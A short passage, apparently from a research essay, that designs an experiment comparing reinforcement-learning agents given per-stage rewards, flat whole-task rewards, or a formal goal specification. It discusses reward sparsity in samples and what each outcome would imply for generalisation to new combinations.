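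The comparison should also vary the number of reward samples. If one situation in 1,000 carries a reward, a random sample of 1,000 has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance of containing no rewards, in which case the agent learns nothing about the goal. A formula specifies the goal however rare it is. The designer could add rewarding situations to the sample, but would have to know which ones they are.

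If the agent with numbers for each stage performed as well as the specification agent, the benefit would come from the software that divides the task, and the policy would gain little from reading the formula. If the agent with numbers for the whole task also performed as well, flat rewards with enough memory and samples would suffice for tasks of that size. If the specification agent did better on unseen conjunctions, with the other conditions equal, that would be direct evidence that structure in the policy's input makes behaviour on new combinations more reliable.
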